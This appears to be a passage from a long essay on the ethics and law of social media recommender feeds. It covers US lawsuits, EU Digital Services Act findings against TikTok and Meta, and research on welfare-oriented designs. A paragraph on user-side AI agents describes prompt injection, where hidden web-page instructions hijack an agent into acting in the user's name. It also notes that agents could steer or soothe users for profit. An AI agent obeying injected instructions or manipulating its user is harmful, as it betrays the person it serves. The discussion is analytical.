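The first *Patterson* ruling gave the companies two defences. According to Cahill's *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect* (2025), the majority held that companies using recommendation algorithms are publishing other people's content and also making editorial decisions that the First Amendment protects. These positions are compatible, though a critic may feel that the companies are claiming a speaker's rights without the responsibilities. An editor who picks a reader's letter exercises her own judgement about somebody else's words, and one can think that the law should protect both.

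*Anderson* also creates a risk for people who sue platforms. If a recommendation is the platform's own speech, Section 230 no longer protects it, but the First Amendment might. In the San Jose case, the companies are challenging a Californian law on First Amendment grounds. The law requires parents' consent before a child can use a personalised feed, and limits children to an hour a day by default. The court refused to suspend the law during the challenge. Techdirt's *algoirthms*, which is very critical of the ruling, describes it as protecting a platform's right to block speech but not to recommend it.

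The Ninth Circuit decided a narrower point that may still have large effects. After a trial judge refused Meta protection under Section 230, the company tried to appeal immediately. The Ninth Circuit said it couldn't, because the law is a defence against liability, not a right to avoid being sued. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that services big and small will now face long and costly lawsuits before they can win. That worry is reasonable for a small forum but less persuasive for a company like Meta, which can afford a long lawsuit. If such a company won early, no one could examine its decisions in court.

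### When another person does the harm

In 2022, a gunman who had absorbed racist conspiracy theories online murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. In the *Patterson* lawsuits, survivors and victims' relatives said that the platforms had promoted extreme content, encouraged compulsive use and helped to radicalise him.

On 23 November 2026, New York's highest court ruled by four votes to three that social media companies were not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting. The majority held that the murders weren't a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of how the companies had designed their platforms (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*). This reflects the familiar moral idea that a person who deliberately commits a crime is responsible for it, and that people whose earlier actions contributed to it usually are not.

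This idea doesn't hold when the harm was foreseeable. A shopkeeper who sells a knife to a man shouting about killing his wife can't excuse himself by saying that somebody else used it. A company may be able to foresee that its feed will make some users lose sleep, but mass murder is so rare that the company would struggle to predict it usefully. The three dissenting judges thought that the families had alleged enough for the case to continue, and noted that the killer had called himself an online "addict" in his diary.

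According to Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, Judge Caitlin Halligan, who gave the majority its fourth vote, agreed with the dissenters that the families had properly alleged that the companies designed addictive products. But she reasoned that the alleged addiction had harmed the gunman, not the plaintiffs. She also feared that if a correlation between social media use and a harmful act were enough for liability, companies could be liable for an enormous range of things users do.

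In a footnote, the majority limited its conclusion to cases where the addictive features harmed someone other than the person suing. A plaintiff like K.G.M. could therefore still bring a claim in New York.

### Paying without a ruling

Governments have sued as well. The day before the K.G.M. verdict, a jury in New Mexico found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal.

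A larger case, brought by US states, opened in Oakland, California, in August. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *The Meta social media trial* that the jury was only advisory. Stanciuc also corrects the widely repeated figure of $1.4 trillion for the amount at stake, which was Meta's own number. California's lawyer had told the court it was $193 billion.

Meta agreed to settle with 47 states soon after the trial started. Clausen and Fernandez (2026), in *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*, report that it also agreed to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The settlement may protect more children than the K.G.M. verdict does, because it changes the products, while the verdict only awarded money to one person. But it ended the trial before the court could decide what Meta had done wrong. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because it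 wants to avoid a small chance of losing $193 billion. Even a 9% chance of that loss would cost more, on average, than $16.8 billion.

### The duty to look for risks

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives very large platforms duties that apply whether or not anyone sues. Article 34 requires them to assess the serious risks their services create, including how the design of their recommender systems influences those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. Both duties resemble what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call active responsibility.

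The Commission, which enforces these rules, announced three relevant preliminary findings in 2026.

| Date | Service | Alleged failure | Change sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Infinite scroll and similar features can put users on "autopilot", and the safeguards are too weak | A different basic design |
| 10 July | Facebook and Instagram | Meta didn't do enough to reduce the risks of infinite scroll and autoplay to mental health | An end to the "addictive" features |
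| 6 November | TikTok | The company didn't properly assess or reduce the risk that its For You feed leads people into "rabbit holes" | A different way of recommending videos |

TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). It had already introduced tools such as screen-time limits. TikTok also rejected the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026).

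A preliminary finding is an accusation that the company can reply to, so none of these announcements establishes a breach. TikTok's February case was still at this stage nine months later, and earlier cases have taken a year or more. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker reports that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, hoped for a turnover of as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

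### Harmless videos in a harmful sequence

The November finding is the most important of the three for the ethics of recommendation, because it concerns the ranking. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* says that endless, repeated exposure to content about sadness, isolation or body image can be harmful. That closely matches the late-night viewer's feed. The Commission also objects that the system treats repeated watching as a positive sign of interest and recommends more of the same, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026).

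Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that a sequence of videos can do harm even if each one follows the platform's rules. Plaintiffs who sued over such a sequence in the US would soon have to argue about Section 230.

Isola also examined the risk assessment that TikTok published in 2025. In it, TikTok acknowledged that repeated viewing of what it calls "Concentrated Content" can damage well-being. Its main safeguard is a model meant to avoid showing several similar videos in a row, but the company didn't say how much repetition it allows. It rated the risk only as part of a broad category that also includes dangerous challenges and excessive use. It rated that category "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them.

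The evidence for that improvement was weak. TikTok cited its removal of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges, but the safeguard deals with videos that don't break the rules, so counting removals can't show whether it works. Isola suggests measuring how often, and for how long, users still receive recommendations that are harmful because they are repeated. TikTok could do this with data it already has.

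### What each approach can miss

The two approaches can reach different results about the same feed. Suppose, for example, that 10% of a million teenagers would develop a serious sleep problem without the feed, and 12% would develop one with it.

| | Without the feed | With the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers with a serious sleep problem | 100,000 | 120,000 |
| Extra cases because of the feed | | 20,000 |
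| Chance that the feed caused a given case | | 1 in 6 |

The feed has harmed 20,000 people, but if one of the 120,000 with the problem sues and has only these figures to rely on, the odds are five to one that she would have had the problem anyway. The feed would have to more than double the rate for the statistics alone to show that it was probably the cause. Her case would be stronger with evidence about her own life, such as records showing that her nights got worse after she joined, or with evidence that the feed aggravated a problem she already had. Many of the 20,000 won't have such evidence, and most will never suspect the feed.

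Negligence claims can therefore miss harm that is common but hard to trace. They also come late, since K.G.M. was an adult when a jury heard what had happened to her as a child. Their advantage is that they make a court hear one person's story in detail.

The European duty would cover the 20,000 without anyone having to identify them. The Commission could demand a safer design as soon as the risk became clear, but a fine wouldn't compensate any of them. Regulation of this kind can also favour a company that writes a thorough assessment and adopts several sensible-looking tools, but leaves its feed almost as harmful as before, over one that neglects its reports but runs a feed that does little damage. The requirement that safeguards be effective is meant to prevent this, but regulators can enforce it only if they measure what happens to users.

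### Guilty in law, harmful in fact?

The K.G.M. verdict is consistent with the experiments in which leaving Facebook or Instagram improved people's mood only slightly, because those experiments measured averages over a few weeks, while the jury considered one person over many years. The verdict is also not a scientific finding, because jurors have to decide on the evidence the lawyers present, even if researchers would ask for another study.

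European findings need careful reading for a different reason. The Commission could show that TikTok never properly checked whether its recommendations draw users into rabbit holes. That would be a real failing, but proving it wouldn't establish how many users have been drawn into one.

The moral question can also have a different answer from the legal one. Section 230 protects companies partly for the sake of everyone who posts online, and New York's judges worried about how far liability would spread. These are reasons not to make a company pay damages, but they don't settle whether it behaved well. Executives who ignored a survey showing widespread regret would deserve the same criticism whether they won or lost in court.

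The late-night viewer would probably win little in an American court. She is an adult with no diagnosed injury, and her complaint is about the selection of videos, which is the part of the system that Section 230 makes hardest to challenge. Her feed would be a good example of the problem that the European Commission wants TikTok to fix, but she wouldn't receive any money if the Commission succeeded.

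## How could a recommender be built to serve its users?

The European Commission wants TikTok to recommend videos differently, but leaves the company to work out how. Researchers have proposed several designs. Some change the system's objective to something closer to what users value. Others let users give instructions in plain words, hold back recommendations that are unlikely to help, or use separate software that chooses recommendations on behalf of the user instead of the platform. A company could also leave its feed as it is and add a friendly bedtime reminder, but when one platform tried this, its users spent more time on the app late at night.

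### The sleep reminder that kept people up

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under thirty seconds, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

The experiment ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. If a user in this group used the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the system added a fixed bonus to the ranking score of the reminder videos. The bonus made a reminder more likely to appear but didn't guarantee it, and it ended once a reminder had appeared in the user's feed. Everyone else got the usual ranking. Luo and colleagues then compared 100,000 users from each group.

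| | During the campaign | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Late-night use | +14.75% | Still +3.6% in the eighth week |
| Total use | +2.18% | About +0.8% to +1% for six weeks, then no detectable difference |

Only 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group, so the effect on those who received one must have been much larger than the difference between the groups. Luo and colleagues estimate that the reminder raised recipients' late-night use by 93%. That is a startling effect for one short video, and somebody should repeat the experiment before relying on the figure. But the direction of the effect looks sound, because the groups showed no difference among users who never opened the app at night, or in time spent on live streams, which the feed ranking doesn't control.

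Luo and colleagues attribute the increase to what they call forced exploration. Suppose the late-night viewer would enjoy celebrity videos, but the system underestimates her interest. It rarely shows her any, so it gets too little evidence from her to change the ranking. The bonus then puts a video on her screen in which a famous actor tells her to go to bed. She watches it, and the system treats this as evidence of what interests her. After the campaign, it shows her more of the videos that celebrity fans watch, and she stays up to watch them.

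The feeds did change in roughly this way. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommended videos about games was 3.9% higher in the treatment group than in the control group, and the share about books was 2.4% lower. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign generally gained the most, but celebrity entertainment itself gained only 0.6%.

The researchers inferred this mechanism from usage records. They expected the biggest change in feeds that had previously contained a moderate amount of celebrity content. Their estimates fit this expectation, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. They also can't fully rule out that the clips worked as advertising for the platform. Habit may also explain part of the persistence, since Allcott and colleagues found in their phone experiment that a temporary change in use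 partly continues after its cause ends.

The campaign would have counted as a success if the platform had judged it by how many people saw a reminder. But the system went on learning how to keep users watching even as the platform showed them the reminders. A better trial would have included a third group who saw the reminders but whose reactions the platform kept out of its training data. If late-night use had risen less in that group, the learning would have been responsible for the difference. The platform could also have asked people how they slept. Luo and colleagues had no measure of welfare, and some users may have been glad of the extra videos, but the campaign still failed at its own aim.

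### Adding what users value to the objective

A company can change what its recommender maximises by asking some users whether a video was worth their time, training a model to predict how other users would answer, and adding that prediction to the ranking score. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) supports using such predictions for users who haven't answered, because the predictions are at least based on what people have said. It also suggests treating widespread regret as a sign that a design is failing its users.

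Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried to infer value from behaviour without a survey. Their method needs one action, which they call an anchor, that clearly shows what a user thinks. For Twitter's notifications they chose the "See less often" button, and assumed nobody presses it on a notification they value.

An invented example shows how an anchor, here the "See less often" button, helps to infer what users value. Suppose that users don't value 500 out of 1,000 notifications, and that they reply to 2% of those they mark "See less often". If the marked ones are typical of unvalued notifications, the 500 will get about 10 replies. If all 1,000 get 100 replies, about 90 went to notifications that users valued, so a reply is strong evidence of value.

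Clicks are hard to interpret because people often open a notification before deciding that they dislike it. If users click on 50% of the marked notifications and 40% of all notifications, the same reasoning attributes 250 of the 400 clicks to unvalued notifications, so a click would seem to be a sign that the user did not value the notification. Milli and colleagues ran into this problem and corrected it by adding to the model the assumption that clicking and opening make people more likely to press the button. The table shows the estimated probability that a user valued a notification, starting from 50%.

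| Behaviour | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 32% | 65% |
| Lingering for over 6 seconds | 26% | 80% |
| Reply | 57% | 93% |
| Lingering for over 12 seconds | 25% | 95% |

After one change to the model, lingering counted as strong evidence of value, whereas before it had counted as evidence against it. There was a good reason for this correction, but Milli and colleagues judged the model mainly by whether its results looked sensible. They didn't compare it with survey answers or test whether users were better off, though they recommend both kinds of check.

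If a video feed adopted this result, it would be bad for the late-night viewer, because the system would treat her lingering as near-proof that she values what she sees. The moral problem is that the choice of anchor defines what "value" means. Someone who never presses the button, perhaps because she doesn't expect it to work, cannot correct such a system when it is wrong about her.

### The articles people wish they wanted to read

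Another proposal is to rank items by what people would ideally want, which brings second-order desires into the objective. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested this with news articles in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 articles and how much they would ideally want to, then trained models on the answers to predict both.

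In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles. Each then received one recommendation from the remaining ten, chosen using their predicted actual preferences, using their predicted ideal preferences, or at random. The algorithm for ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the one for actual preferences a paternity scandal. Everyone had to read the recommended article, even those who would have chosen not to.

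The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two algorithms would have made different picks. The scores in every row but the first are averages on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
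| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People enjoyed the scandal more but thought the finance tips did them more good. A hedonist might prefer the first algorithm on this evidence, at least if the tips never made anyone happier later. People also reported being "better off" straight after reading a single article. Someone who thinks she ought to read about pensions will probably say that doing so did her good, even if she never opens a pension.

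Users' ideals can also be adopted from other people or too strict to live by. A feed of only finance tips would be dreary after a bad day, even for someone who had asked for it. And a platform has to infer users' ideals, as it now infers their preferences, so users need a way to correct its model.

### Telling the feed what to show

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let users correct a recommender in ordinary language. A user might type that she wants films like *Her* but not about AI, or no politics after 8 p.m. Their method adds one term to the usual score:

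Score = usual score + w × v(user, item, request)

Here *v* estimates how satisfied this user would be with the item, given her request, and *w* sets how much the request counts. A language model could estimate *v* well, but running it on every item for each request would be far too slow. The researchers therefore had one make 220,000 such judgements about films in advance and trained a faster model to imitate them. The faster model converts each film into a list of numbers ahead of time and converts each request into another list when the user types it. The system then compares the two lists to get *v*. This is fast enough to use both in selecting which items to consider and in ordering them.

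In a study with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films, the method increased their satisfaction and sense of control without reducing engagement. The result is promising, but the study was very small, and people choosing a film are usually more deliberate than people scrolling through a feed.

Much depends on *w*. Suppose the late-night viewer asks not to be shown anything sad after midnight. In the earlier examples, the video about loneliness scored 3.65 and the pleasant clip scored 2.86. The results below assume that *v* is 0.1 for the video and 0.9 for the clip.

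| Weight on the request | Loneliness video | Pleasant clip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.65 | 2.86 |
| 0.5 | 3.70 | 3.31 |
| 2 | 3.85 | 4.66 |

At a weight of 0.5, the platform takes her request into account but still shows her the sad video first. Stray and colleagues cite research showing that placebo controls, which change nothing, can make users more satisfied. A company could therefore add a request box, report that people like it, and barely change their feeds. Carroll and colleagues mention that platforms could let users set the weight themselves, which would make this harder.

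Even a control that works protects only the people who use it. According to Carroll and colleagues, users rarely use existing controls, such as "See less often" buttons. The late-night viewer might type a sensible request on Sunday afternoon and delete it at one in the morning. Whether the app should make her wait before the deletion takes effect depends on how far she should be able to restrict her own later choices, and she could decide that on Sunday too.

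### Recommending nothing

A recommender normally picks the best item available, however bad the selection is. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* proposes that a system suggesting places to go should sometimes keep quiet. It defines the net benefit of an outing as the enjoyment minus the cost of getting there in time and money, and gives two rules for deciding whether to suggest it:

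- Positive Utility Probability: suggest the outing only if the chance that its net benefit is at least zero reaches some threshold.
- Regret Minimization: suggest it only if its expected net benefit falls short of the best alternative by no more than a set amount.

In this invented example, the threshold is 60% and the permitted shortfall is 1. The system's estimate of each net benefit has a standard deviation of 4.

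| Outing | Enjoyment | Cost | Net benefit | Chance of at least zero | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby café | 5 | 1 | 4 | 84% | 0 |
| Restaurant across town | 8 | 6 | 2 | 69% | 2 |
| Distant concert | 5 | 6 | −1 | 40% | 5 |

A system based only on enjoyment would suggest the restaurant. The restaurant passes the first rule but fails the second, because the café would be better. The concert fails both. When no option passes both rules, the system makes no suggestion and lets people choose for themselves.

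The researchers tested the rules on 250 simulated people in a simulated city. The system learned from their reactions for 59 days, and the researchers measured the results on day 60.

| System | Average net benefit | Outings with a net loss | People worse off than with their own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 0.052 | 41.5% | |
| Standard recommender | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% |
| Probability rule, 60% threshold | 0.231 | 24.8% | 32.2% |
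| Regret rule | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% |

The regret rule closed about half the gap between the standard recommender and one with perfect knowledge of people's preferences. More caution didn't always help, because when the required probability reached 90%, the system made no suggestions, and people lost the good ones along with the bad. Under either rule, nearly a third of the simulated people were still worse off than if they had chosen for themselves.

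For the late-night viewer, the main downside of another video is lost sleep. A feed that took this into account might show her five videos and then stop, whereas an ordinary feed never runs out. The simulated people reported their satisfaction after each outing, so a real app would need similar reports or a substitute.

The probability rule also ignores how bad a bad result would be. It would allow a suggestion with a 70% chance of a pleasant evening and a 30% chance of a dreadful one. Whoever sets the threshold decides how much risk users should take, and users may reasonably want to set it themselves. An adventurous person might accept more failures to get a few wonderful surprises.

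### An agent that works for the user

All these designs leave the platform in charge. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) want to replace the platform's recommender with a language model agent, a program that uses a language model to plan tasks and carry them out with other software. They object that current recommenders rely too much on users' behaviour, weaken people's control over their own attention, and depend on mass surveillance, which favours the biggest platforms because they have the most data.

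An agent could judge a video by comparing its content with a written description of what the user wants, so it wouldn't need data on what millions of other people clicked on. The late-night viewer might tell it that she likes something funny before bed, wants to stop at midnight, and would like to hear about local events she could go to alone. The agent would write this down in a profile that she could read and edit. It would then search several sites, keep track of what it had already shown her, and explain each choice if she asked. It could also follow her friends across different networks, so she could keep up with them without opening every app.

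Whether an agent works for its user depends first on who controls it. Lazar and colleagues hope that individuals and small companies will run their own agents, using models that anyone can download. In 2025 they thought that the most capable models of the time might run on consumer devices within two years. But they warn that if people come to do everything through agents, technology companies could gain even finer control over users' lives. An agent supplied by the company that runs a user's feed could affect what she buys and whom she answers, as well as what she watches.

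An agent would need less data about other people but perhaps more about her. The feed had to guess that she was lonely from what she lingered on, whereas she might simply tell the agent. Anyone who got hold of the agent's profile of her would learn it too. Agents are also open to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Lazar and colleagues accept that no current system is immune, but say the threat isn't clearly worse than the status quo. This seems to understate the risk, because a hijacked agent could act in her name, while a hijacked feed could only show her the wrong videos.

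The agent could also end up with the same incentives as existing recommenders. A company that earned advertising money or commissions from its agent would have a reason to steer the user, and a friendly explanation of each choice might make the steering harder to notice. An agent trained on her satisfaction might learn to soothe her, as in the example of Alice and the junk food. Paying for the agent by subscription would help, particularly if she could take her profile to a competitor. She should also be able to find out whether anyone else pays the company for what the agent does.

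Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, calls such agents "Attention Guardians" and expects the major platforms to stop them from browsing on a user's behalf. They would work more easily on networks with open protocols, such as Bluesky. Carroll and colleagues cite a 2025 project by Malki and others that used language models to build custom Bluesky feeds. Malki's team concluded that people should be able to adjust a feed while reading it, without a separate set-up process.

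There is little evidence so far that agents would leave people better off. Lazar and colleagues cite a study in which written profiles predicted preferences about as well as an older statistical method, but poor prediction was never the main complaint against feeds. They say the only decisive test is to build complete systems and evaluate them. Such a test should also look at effects on other people. If everybody has a private agent, users may find it even harder to compare what they see. Lazar and colleagues also take seriously the worry that social media could become a "ghost town" visited mostly by software.

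### Is designing for welfare paternalistic?

A company that recommends finance tips in place of scandal can be accused of paternalism, or interfering with people's choices for their own good. Replying that every ranking promotes something doesn't answer the objection, since someone who resents being steered towards whatever makes the company money may resent being steered towards self-improvement just as much.

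A better reply, from Khambatta and colleagues, is that nudges usually require an official or a manager to decide what is good for everyone, whereas their algorithm is designed to serve each person's own ideals. This removes much of the paternalism if the user has stated those ideals and can change them, but less if a model has inferred them from her reactions to 42 articles. Many people in the phone experiment didn't want to cut down, and a feed that kept urging them to stop would be serving somebody else's ideal.

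The hardest cases are requests that may harm the user. Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform should refuse to show someone the dieting videos she wants if it can infer that she has an eating disorder. The answer depends largely on how reliable the inference is. If 1% of a million users have an eating disorder, and a detector flags 80% of them and 5% of everyone else, it will flag 8,000 users who have a disorder and 49,500 who don't.

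| | Has an eating disorder | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,000 | 49,500 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 940,500 |

Only about 14% of the people flagged have the disorder. Blocking the videos for everyone flagged would override the wishes of 49,500 people who don't have it and so wouldn't benefit in this way. Some of them may be trying to lose weight on a doctor's advice. The platform could instead stop recommending dieting videos to the people it flagged, but still let them search for the videos. Those without the disorder would lose little, because nobody has a strong claim to be sent dieting videos she didn't ask for. Inferring who has the disorder would still intrude on people's privacy, so a platform might do better to limit repeated dieting videos for everyone.

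Involving users in the design would make a recommender less paternalistic. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) warn that calling everyone affected a "stakeholder" hides differences in power, which participatory design tries to confront. The Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests that small groups of users could work out together what a platform should aim for, and that the platform could apply their conclusions to everyone. Such a panel would have a better claim to speak for users than a product team, but it would still be deciding for millions of people who took no part, and they should be able to opt out.

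### Who would pay for it?

The other general objection is that a company that makes money from users' attention won't adopt a design that reduces that attention. The Berkman Klein Center, introducing the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), notes that maximising short-term clicks and views suits platforms funded by advertising.

Forethought, a research organisation, has sketched a recommender that aims for long-term endorsement, meaning that users are glad days or weeks later that they saw something. As Griffith describes it in *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations*, the system would ask people to look back on what they had seen, interview them, and combine several kinds of evidence about their preferences. Developers could build it into a new platform or offer it as an add-on that filters an existing one.

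Griffith calls the sketch technically sound but thinks it should cover money in more detail. About twelve years earlier, Griffith had built a recommender for a job site using a simple method that suggested jobs viewed by people with similar interests. Griffith thinks it worked because everyone wanted the same result. Employers paid the site to find suitable staff, and a user who found a job and never came back counted as a success. A dating app with the same method would do worse, because it loses paying customers whenever a match lasts. Griffith expects Instagram would quickly block an add-on that made its feed better for users and less profitable for advertisers.

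The dating example shows that subscriptions may not solve the problem. A subscriber pays for as long as she still needs the service, which may give the company a reason not to meet the need. Even in Griffith's success story, where the site's interests were close to its users' interests, a good recommendation could still lose the site money. The recommendation page earned nothing and drew people away from the search page, which made money, and this cost the site thousands of dollars a day.

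The experiment by Khambatta and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much a company's source of income matters. Ranking by ideal preferences rather than actual ones reduced the share of people who chose to read the article by 23%, and raised the amount people said they would pay for the service by 19%. A company paid per click would reject the change, while one paid by subscribers might adopt it. The 19% gain is less certain than the 23% loss, because people often say they would pay more than they really would.

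A calmer feed doesn't always reduce attention, as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found on X. A company that looks only at this quarter's figures may also overlook users who will eventually leave. These are reasons to test better designs instead of assuming they would hurt the business too much. These reasons don't apply when the better design works by getting people to stop, as it would for the late-night viewer.

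If serving users better would reduce a company's advertising income, somebody has to change what the company is paid for or what it is allowed to do. Khambatta and colleagues suggest that policymakers start by encouraging companies to reveal what their algorithms optimise and to give users more control over it. A rule that applied to every large platform would also protect a company that adopted a better design from losing users to a rival with a more compulsive feed. The company would still lose advertising income when people spent less time on its platform, so regulators would have to check whether the feed had changed.
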